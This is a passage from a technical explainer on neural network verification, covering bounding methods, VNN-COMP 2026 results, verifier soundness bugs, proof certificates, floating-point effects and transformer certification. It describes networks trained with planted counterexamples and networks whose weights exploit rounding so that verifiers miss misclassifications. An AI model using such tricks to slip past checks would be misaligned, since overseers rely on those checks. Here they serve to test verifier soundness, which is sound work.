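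A verifier can also split the input region. If we cut the range of x₂ into four pieces of length 0.5, plain intervals are enough to prove our claim. For example, when x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, a is at most 2 and b is at most 0.5, so y is at most 2.5. The other three pieces give the same bound. Pieces of length d give the bound 2+d, so this method can prove any bound above 2 but not 2 itself.

Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. A small colour photograph of 32×32 pixels has 3,072, and halving the range of each would give 2^3072 pieces. But some image properties have few dimensions. Singh and colleagues proved that a network's label for an image stays the same over a range of rotations by splitting the range of angles into small pieces and proving the property for each piece.

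### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, the verifier that researchers built for ACAS Xu in 2017, searches for a counterexample and proves the property if none exists. It starts from the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, and at first allows values that violate the ReLU equations. To look for y=2.5 in our example, it might begin with x₁=x₂=0 and set both hidden units to 1.25. The sums are all correct, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1.25.

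Reluplex then tries to repair the units one at a time. Raising a and b to 1.25 would require x₁=1.25, which is outside the region. Lowering one unit to 0 would require the other to be 2.5, which is above its maximum. When repairs to a unit keep failing, Reluplex splits on that unit's sign. Ideally, most units in a large network never need a split.

Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable unit gets a switch d, which has to be 0 or 1. If the unit's input is z and its output is h, the constraints are:

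- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ ud
- h ≤ z − l(1−d)

With d=1 these force h=z, and with d=0 they force h=0, so together they describe ReLU exactly. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1. In our example the last two constraints are then h≤2d and h≤z+2−2d. Adding them gives 2h≤z+2, or h≤z/2+1, which is the earlier upper line. So the solver's first estimate is 3, and it gets to 2 by fixing the switches at 0 or 1, which amounts to splitting on signs. The two methods therefore overlap, and modern verifiers mix them freely.

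### Why some networks take so long

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. The slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* credit this result to the Reluplex paper. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof turns a propositional formula into a network. The formula is made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", all of which have to be true, and each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1. Each clause gets a hidden unit, which for this example is ReLU(r−p−q). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the unit is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so for these inputs it is 1 only if every clause is true.

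The construction must still exclude inputs such as 0.5. For each letter p, the expression ReLU(p)−ReLU(2p−1) is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these expressions. Some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 exactly when some valuation makes the formula true. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a valuation that makes it true, and this problem is NP-complete. Verification is no harder than this, because anyone who guesses the right sign for every unit can find the counterexample by linear programming.

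The theorem is about the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 networks built in this way from random formulas with up to 100 letters, and four verifiers solved all of them.

How long a proof takes depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. Suppose some value z in a network is always between 0 and 2. Replacing it with 1+ReLU(z−1)−ReLU(1−z), which always equals z, leaves the network's output unchanged but adds two unstable units. A tool called Relusplitter makes verification problems harder by destabilising units without changing the function. On the competition's Relusplitter benchmark, a basic verifier without splitting solved 52 of the 120 problems, while the two best verifiers solved all 120.

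### Training a network to be provable

Changing the network can also make a proof easier. In our example, we could add one more unit and output 2−ReLU(2−y) instead of y. The output stays the same in the region because y is never above 2 there. Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, can now prove the claim, since it gives y in [0, 4], 2−y in [−2, 2], ReLU(2−y) in [0, 2], and the output in [0, 2].

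*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* proves that, for every continuous function on a bounded region, there is a network that approximates it as closely as we like and on which interval propagation gives nearly exact bounds. This doesn't mean training will find such a network.

In certified training, the training program also runs interval propagation on a region around each example, and adjusts the weights to try to raise the proved lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels. This is practical because the bound is a formula made of sums, products and ReLUs, so the program can work out how each weight affects it.

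The price is accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that combines interval bounds with examples altered to fool the network, and contributed them to the 2026 competition. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which it is correct and a verifier has also proved that no allowed change to the pixels alters the label. A change of 8/255 means that every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 8 steps. These are the results that the competition report gives for 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each proof:

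| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

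CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, and ordinary networks label well over 90% of them correctly. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly, and has been proved robust on little more than a third of the images. Kaulen describes these classifiers as state of the art for certified robustness.

Timeouts may explain part of the gap between standard and certified accuracy. For the standard network at 8/255, the gap is 21.7 percentage points, and timeouts can account for at most 1.34 of them. So for about a fifth of the test images, the network gives the right label but the verifier found a small change to the image that makes the label wrong. A better verifier couldn't certify those images, because the property is false for them. For the wide network at 2/255, the gap is 25.1 points and the verifier timed out on 14.33%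 of the images, so timeouts may account for more than half of the gap. Widening that network raised its standard accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, perhaps only because the proofs got harder.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The annual competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice. In 2026 its organisers ranked 13 tools, all run on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16.

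The regular track, the main part of the competition, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. It included every benchmark that at least half of the participants voted for, and the rest formed a smaller extended track.

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
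| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, runs on graphics processors, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Its team had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. It came first again in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a regular track of 16 benchmarks.

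Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It solved 98% as many instances as a verifier built on years of published research. Vibecheck drew on that research for its bounds and splitting, but its developers think its branch-and-bound solver may be new. This suggests that building a verifier for an unusual kind of network now takes much less work.

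The totals depend partly on one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Both leading tools solved all of them. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the regular track instead of 94%. The official score gives each benchmark equal weight, so safeNLP's size does not affect it.

The benchmarks cover fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small set of weights all over an image), image generators and small vision transformers. Their sizes range from about 100 parameters, meaning weights and constants, to 138 million. Here are some of them, with α,β-CROWN's results:

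| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP | sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | networks with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
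| TinyImageNet | convolutional image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| cGAN | image generators with a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | large convolutional image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 instances, each in less than two minutes.

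Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers (ViT) about two thousand times smaller. This is partly because of the choice of properties. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most units stable, whereas the ViT properties let every pixel change. The ViT benchmark also excludes every instance that a simple method could prove. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is.

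A small parameter count can also mean that the proof covers only part of a system. The safeNLP classifiers work on lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier doesn't check the much larger language model that turns sentences into these numbers. More than half of the safeNLP regions contained a counterexample, even though the networks' designers had trained them to resist this kind of change.

### Choosing a method

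Anyone trying to prove a property of a network has to decide how much computing time a tighter bound is worth. Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it can be repeated at every step of training. Linear bounds take more computation but can prove more properties. Many other ways to describe sets of values fall between these two or go beyond them in precision and computing time. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) notes that polyhedra, which can record any linear relation between values, are often more precise than simpler descriptions but require a lot of computation. Splitting can settle every case for a ReLU network, but nobody can predict how long it will take.

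SuperSimple shows roughly what a verifier can do without splitting. Kaulen wrote it as a deliberately basic baseline that searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds, and then stops. It solved almost half of the regular track. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against the winner's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs, against 1,982. That comparison is somewhat unfair to simple methods, because several benchmarks leave out the instances that such methods can prove. On malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances.

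It makes sense to start with a counterexample search and linear bounds, and to use splitting only where they don't settle whether the property holds. For a small controller that engineers will verify once and then use for years, a complete method is worth days of computing. For a classifier that developers retrain every week, it probably isn't, and certified training may be a better choice if the application can tolerate lower accuracy. A user can also accept a weaker guarantee, either one that covers only smaller changes to the input or a probabilistic one, such as the verifier NNV offers for networks too large for its other methods.

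Even a complete verifier has a time limit, and a timeout is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails. Kaulen and colleagues quote PyRAT's developers as promising a definite answer for ReLU networks "given enough time". The 77 unsolved transformer instances had a limit of 100 seconds each. Researchers should count timeouts as unproved, as certified accuracy does, and report their number separately so that readers can tell whether the network is fragile or the verifier is slow.

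## How to check the verifier and the deployed network

The soundness arguments for intervals, linear bounds and splitting are short, but the programs that implement these methods are long. A verifier has to read a network file, handle many kinds of layer, call outside solvers and use a graphics processor efficiently. A mistake in any of this can make it report a false property as proved. Arithmetic is a separate problem, because most verifiers prove properties of a real-number model of the network, while the deployed network rounds nearly every result.

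Users can check a counterexample from a verifier by running the network on it, but they have no such check when the verifier reports only that a property holds. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant had found a counterexample to any of these properties, so no other result contradicted Marabou's. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it called.

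### Tests with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues wanted test problems with answers that they knew and the verifiers' developers didn't. They made them by training networks to be wrong at chosen points:

1. Pick 10 random inputs, each with a region around it, and choose a random point near the edge of each region.
2. Train the network to give the wrong label at the chosen points and the right label everywhere else in the regions.
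3. Discard any planted counterexample that a strong automatic search can find, since most verifiers start with such a search and would never get to the proof.

Step 2 is difficult because ordinary training would make the network very wrong at the chosen point, and the error would spread to neighbouring points, making it easy to find. The training therefore stopped reinforcing the wrong label once that label led by 0.01, but kept correcting errors that searches had found in the last 300 rounds. In one network, the planted points were on average 0.00026 away from inputs with the right label, in regions that extend 0.5 in every direction.

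The benchmark has 26 small networks, and 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples survived the strong search. (Each network also comes with 10 ordinary regions, so developers can't assume that every property is false.) A verifier that reports a proof for a region with a planted counterexample has a bug. These are the false proofs that the team found:

| Verifier | Kind of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
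| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | average pooling | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformers, tanh | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | – | 0 |

(Tanh is a smooth alternative to ReLU. The last two verifiers don't support the vision transformers.)

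An average pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average of each window. The window's width and the distance it moves each time are separate settings, but the auto_LiRPA library's code for bounding this layer treated them as equal. When they differed, it gave wrong bounds without warning. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use auto_LiRPA, so the two verifiers produced the same false results. Anyone who runs a second verifier as a check should find out what code it shares with the first. The library's developers have fixed the bug. Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's false proofs, though its developers suspect the link to the commercial solver Gurobi.

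No verifier gave a false proof for the 16 networks that contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. This is encouraging, since verifiers have handled these layers the longest. But the networks were hard for their size, and a verifier that runs out of time can't give a false proof. With 100 seconds for each problem, PyRAT proved only 25% of the ordinary regions even for the simplest convolutional networks, so its lack of false proofs is weaker evidence than it seems.

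### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists how many of each tool's answers in the regular track were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect or without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
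| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The list doesn't separate false proofs from missing or badly written counterexamples, which are much less worrying. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples made them invalid, so many of its 955 failures may be correct answers with faulty counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second overall, isn't on the list.

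However, a short entry in this list doesn't show that a tool is sound. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. In that case, they count a proof as wrong only if another tool reports a counterexample and they find it valid, so a false proof that nobody refutes scores as well as a correct one.

SobolBox runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found comes close to violating that property. Its developer says these reports are unsound, because the search may have missed the true extremes. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and counted only two failures against it. Most of the 204 properties are probably true, but SobolBox hasn't proved them.

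Problems with known answers help check a verifier. The 2026 competition included 60 instances from a version of SoundnessBench, as well as the networks built from logical formulas, of which 50 have a counterexample and 50 don't. In the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, about 18% of the properties have counterexamples and were deliberately kept to catch unsound tools. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

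### Certificates and Farkas' lemma

Proving a large verifier correct line by line would be nearly infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. The verifier can then contain any number of bugs, as Lean's elaborator can, because a bad certificate will fail the check.

Farkas' lemma describes what the certificate should look like for linear inequalities. If each inequality has the form "linear expression ≥ number", the inequalities have no common solution exactly when we can multiply each one by some nonnegative number, add the results, and get 0 ≥ c for a positive number c.

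For example, take

- 2x − 3y ≥ 4
- −4x + 6y ≥ −5

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and the second by 1 gives 4x − 6y ≥ 8 and −4x + 6y ≥ −5. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 3, so no x and y satisfy both. The certificate consists of the two multipliers, 2 and 1.

A checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma. Any x and y that satisfied both inequalities would also satisfy their sum, 0 ≥ 3, which is false, so no such x and y exist. The harder half guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution, so the verifier can always find some. The simplex method produces them as a by-product of its search.

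A ReLU network is linear in each case once the verifier has split on signs, so its certificate is a tree of cases with a set of multipliers at the end of each branch. Take the network from the last section, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), where a = x₁+x₂, b = x₁−x₂, and both inputs are between −1 and 1. To certify that y is always below 2.5, we suppose that y ≥ 2.5 and derive a contradiction in every case:

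| Case | y equals | Add up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a≥0, b≥0 | 2x₁ | y ≥ 2.5 and twice −x₁ ≥ −1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| a≥0, b≤0 | x₁+x₂ | y ≥ 2.5, −x₁ ≥ −1 and −x₂ ≥ −1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| a≤0 | ReLU(b) | y ≥ 2.5 and −ReLU(b) ≥ −2 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |

The last row needs an extra step because −ReLU(b) ≥ −2 isn't one of the given inequalities. We first add x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 to get b ≤ 2. We then use the rule that if a unit's input is at most 2, so is its output. The checker has a short list of such rules for ReLU and confirms that each use matches one of them. It also confirms that the cases cover every input. It can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for anything.

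Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates of this kind to Marabou and tested them on four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of the 180 cases. The certificates had over 1.46 million branches, and all but 77 passed the check. The failures affected 16 of the 113 proofs, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. The team then ran cvc5, a slower general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, on the 77 failed branches, and it confirmed each in under 20 seconds. So Marabou's answers were right in all 113 cases, assuming cvc5 made no mistake.

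That is a good result for Marabou, and it suggests using a fast verifier to produce most of the proof and a slow, exact solver to repair the few places where rounding made it invalid. Writing the certificates added only 5.7% to the running time on average, but that figure doesn't include the slowdown from switching off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which the certificates didn't yet support. The certificates also didn't cover Marabou's preprocessing of the problem, so a bug there could still have led to a false result with a valid certificate.

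### Who checks the checker?

The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program that itself used rounded arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. Imandra calculates with exact numbers, so the new checker makes no rounding errors.

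Desmartin and colleagues proved the most important parts of the argument. They showed that if the checker accepts the multipliers at the end of a branch, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also showed that the two cases for a ReLU unit cover all the possibilities, and that all eight of Marabou's rules for tightening ReLU bounds are sound. They left for future work the theorem that would combine these parts to show that whenever the checker accepts a whole certificate, the network has no counterexample. The verified Lean kernels already have an overall theorem of this kind.

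The Imandra checker is also slow. The team ran both checkers on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot, and both accepted all of them. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, which is roughly 2,000 times as long but still acceptable for a small controller. The team thinks much of the difference comes from data structures it chose to make the checker easier to prove correct, so a faster version seems possible.

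For larger networks, the size of the certificates is a problem. A counterexample is always short, but a proof that a property holds can need exponentially many cases. If every true property had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to shorten the certificates by proving the property for a smaller network. Suppose that two hidden units always have values between 1.8 and 2.2, and that the next layer adds half of each. We can replace both units with the interval [1.8, 2.2]. The smaller network then outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. A certificate has two parts, one showing that the smaller network has the property and one showing that its range covers the original output. Elboher, Isac and colleagues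 have not yet measured how much this shortens the certificates.

If a program translates the network file or the property into the wrong equations, a certificate for those equations doesn't show that the network has the property. Until 2026 the competition's format for properties had no well-defined syntax. Every team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers in several languages.

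### Proving the bounding rules themselves

Marabou's certificates suit its own kind of search. Many fast verifiers instead rely on a large collection of rules for bounding the output of each kind of layer, and a researcher who invents a new rule has to prove it sound. Avaljot Singh and colleagues showed in 2025 how to automate such proofs. The researcher writes the rule in a small special-purpose language, and a tool uses an automatic solver to check whether the bounds always contain the true output.

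For the upper line over ReLU, the solver must prove that ReLU(z) ≤ u(z−l)/(u−l) whenever l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. Suppose the designer forgets the −l in the numerator and writes uz/(u−l). With l=−2, u=2 and z=1, the supposed upper bound is 0.5, but ReLU(1) is 1. A solver finds this kind of mistake at once, but ordinary tests of the whole verifier might miss it for years.

The faulty rule in the pooling bug is sound for windows that move by exactly their own width, so someone could have proved it sound for those windows. The program would still have had to check this condition before using the rule.

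### One sum with two answers

All these methods concern the real-number model, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. Between 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) and 2^54, it can represent only even whole numbers, and the gaps widen above that. For example, 2^53+1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule gives 2^53.

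Now add 2^53, 1 and −2^53 in two different orders:

| Order | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 | 2^53 (the 1 gets lost) | 0 |
| 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 | 0 | 1 |

The exact answer is 1. The effect also occurs with everyday numbers, though it is tiny. In the same format, (0.1+0.2)+0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1+(0.2+0.3) gives 0.6.

Each unit in a network adds up a long list of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. Graphics processors split sums among many small processors, so the order can change from one run to the next.

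Verifiers are also subject to rounding error, so careful ones round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This guarantees that the exact value lies within the bounds. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the value the deployed network computes may lie outside them.

The sum above shows why. Suppose the verifier uses the second order. It gets the interval [0, 0] after the first step and [1, 1] at the end, with no rounding. The final interval contains the exact answer, 1, but not the 0 that the deployed network computes if it uses the first order. A verifier using exact arithmetic would have the same problem, because it would also get 1.

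Szász and colleagues show that the problem affects linear bounds as well as plain intervals. To test it in practice, they built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify in others. Every verifier they tried missed at least some of the misclassifications.

In an honestly trained network, rounding rarely changes a score by much, so it mainly threatens properties that hold by a very small margin. But a network from an untrusted source may contain weights chosen to exploit rounding, and then a proof about the real-number model offers little protection.

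### Covering the deployed network

**Fixing the order.** Szász and colleagues also prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier adds in the same order as the network and uses the same number format. In our example, the verifier would round 2^53+1 down to 2^53 and up to 2^53+2. Subtracting 2^53 gives [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer and the 0 that the network computes.

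This suits a small controller on a single processor, where engineers can specify the order of every operation. It is much harder on a graphics processor, because the fastest libraries determine the order. Updating the library can also invalidate the proof, even if the network's weights stay the same.

**Allowing for every order.** If the order is unknown, we can ask for bounds that hold for all orders. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard, and they prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it.

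A verifier doesn't need the exact worst case, though. An over-approximation is enough, and there is a standard one in numerical analysis. Rounding changes the result of each addition by a factor between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is 2^−53 in the 64-bit format and 2^−24 in the 32-bit format. When n numbers are summed, each goes through at most n−1 additions, whatever the order, so the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most about (n−1)ε times the sum of the numbers' absolute values.

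For our three numbers this is about 2 × 2^−53 × 2^54 = 4. The verifier would report that the result is between about −3 and 5, which is correct for every order of addition but not very informative. The bound is much smaller for ordinary units. If a unit adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 100, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about 0.006. A verifier can widen each unit's interval by that unit's error bound and carry the wider intervals forward. If rounding can move each final score by at most 0.02, a proved lead of more than 0.04 is safe.

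This still assumes that the library adds up the products. Some libraries instead rearrange convolutions algebraically to use fewer multiplications, and the bound doesn't cover those rearrangements. The user also has to verify the weights as the deployed network stores them, since shortening 32-bit weights to 16 bits produces a different network.

Another option is **fixed-point arithmetic**, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/1,024. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition makes no difference. Products still need rounding, but each rounding error is at most one unit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to soundness for deployed networks. The range of numbers is limited, so the proof must also show that no sum overflows, as it had to for our program on the 8-bit machine. This seems a good trade-off for a network on a cheap embedded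 chip, since such chips often use whole-number arithmetic anyway.

The competition needs a rule for counterexamples that violate a property by less than the rounding error. Earlier editions allowed a fixed tolerance, so one tool could get credit for proving a property while another got credit for a "counterexample" that violated only a relaxed version of it.

In 2026 the organisers made the rule stricter. The input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed region. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported a proof lose points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

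For example, the largest output of our small network is exactly 2, so y is always below 2.00005. A tool that submits x₁=x₂=1 as a counterexample is wrong, but it scores as well as a tool with a correct proof because the output there is only 0.00005 short of a violation. This scoring is fair for a contest between tools that round differently, but it doesn't show how the network behaves elsewhere. The organisers acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its results on borderline cases aren't final.

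A user with a particular machine can do better by searching for counterexamples on that machine, using the software that will run there. Any counterexample found this way is a real failure of the deployed network, even if the real-number model handles the same input correctly. Finding none does not prove the network correct, but the search takes little effort and tests hardware and software that no proof has covered.

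*TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks inside Lean, with a single semantics for both running a network and proving theorems about it. Nobody has to translate the network into a second format for the verifier, so translation can't introduce a mistake like the one about pooling windows.

Running a large network at a useful speed requires GPU kernels, hand-tuned routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. (These are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) TorchLean leaves them in the trusted base, which means it assumes they are correct without proving it. If a routine adds numbers in a different order from the Lean definition, the theorem is still true of the definition, but the graphics processor may compute a different result.

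## What can be guaranteed about large models

In the 2026 competition, vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters were already hard to verify. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is also a transformer and has 124 million parameters. Researchers have proved some narrow properties of such models, but for broader properties they can offer only estimates and statistical guarantees.

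### Bounds for transformers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then outputs a score for every token that could come next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible texts just ten tokens long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every text, because the model could fail on the last one left. A feasible proof therefore has to use the model's weights.

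The hard part is attention, which lets each token use information from others. An attention layer has several heads. For each token, a head scores the tokens available to it by multiplying vectors that all depend on the input. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to output an average of vectors.

Intervals work badly for both steps because they don't capture what the multiplied vectors have in common or the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights in [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.3]. From the intervals alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so we can't prove that the first is the largest. But since the weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.1, the second is at most 0.4, so the first is the largest.

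Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep both kinds of information. They describe each value by a polynomial in shared variables, so multiplying two values gives another polynomial and loses nothing, and they add the constraint on the weights. In their tests, every coordinate of every token's vector could move by a small amount:

| Model and property | Allowed change | Certified | No counterexample found |
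|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny: sentiment of a sentence | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2: a first-layer head's top token | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2: a second-layer head's top token | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters): a second-layer head's top token | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2: next token, among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2: next token, among all 50,257 | 0.002 | 40.0% | – |

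The last column gives the share of cases in which an automatic search found no counterexample, so no sound method could certify a larger share. The bounds are nearly as tight as possible for GPT-2's first layer but loose for the second layer of GPT-2 medium, where each text took about 45 minutes.

Only the first-layer result is a proof in the sense of the earlier sections. The others include an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then multiplied by a safety factor of up to 2. Samples can miss the true maximum, which is also why SobolBox's reports aren't proofs. Zhang and colleagues still call all their results sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. They also have a formula that bounds the error with certainty, but on a small four-layer transformer it gave a value at least 75 times the sampled estimate, so they would presumably have certified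 much less with it.

The regions are also very small. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region around a text contains no other text, and running the model on that one text already shows what it does with it. The certificates cover small disturbances to the vectors, such as rounding errors, but not rewording.

Robustness to rewording often does not hold. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym and found that GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. No verifier can prove robustness in those cases, and it isn't clear that the model should be robust in all of them. "A strong cup of" suggests coffee or tea more than "a powerful cup of" does, and, as with pedestrians, nobody has written down the right answer.

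Some properties of text classifiers are easier to defend. Casadio and colleagues describe earlier work verifying that deleting words from the input doesn't make a model more confident. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies set-based verification to gender bias and to detecting toxic text after synonym substitutions.

Intervals can also become far too wide on long texts. Some language models read one token at a time and update a fixed list of numbers, the state. Suppose the state is two numbers, u and v, and each step replaces them with 0.6(u+v) and 0.6(u−v). Two steps multiply both numbers by 0.72, so an early disturbance fades. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that the new u and v come from the same old ones, so the intervals widen by a factor of 1.2 at every step. After 128 steps the disturbance has shrunk to less than a billionth of its size, while the intervals are more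 than ten billion times as wide as at the start.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in two standard designs, GRU and LSTM. Moving the changed token from 1 to 128 steps before the output reduced the size of the change that intervals could certify by a factor of at least 1,000 for the typical document. At 1,024 steps, the proofs failed even with more precise sets. Intervals didn't collapse for Mamba and one other design, which both update each number in the state separately and multiply it only by nonnegative factors. In these designs, a larger old value never gives a smaller new one, so the endpoints of an interval stay accurate. Developers who want provable behaviour over long texts may gain more from choosing such a design than from a better verifier.

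### Compact proofs

The methods above use a network's weights but no explanation of how it does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer, attention-only transformers to output the largest of K numbers, and tried 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy.

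A simplified network shows how this works. The input is four numbers from 0 to 63, which makes 64⁴ or about 16.8 million inputs. Running the network on all of them is a valid proof, but a long one. Suppose somebody has studied the weights and thinks that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. That suggests a shorter proof:

1. Check that each number's attention score is at least 2 higher than the score of the number below it. Softmax makes weights proportional to e^score, so each smaller number gets at most e^−2, or about 0.135, times the weight of the largest. The largest then gets at least 1/(1+3×0.135), or 0.71, of the total.
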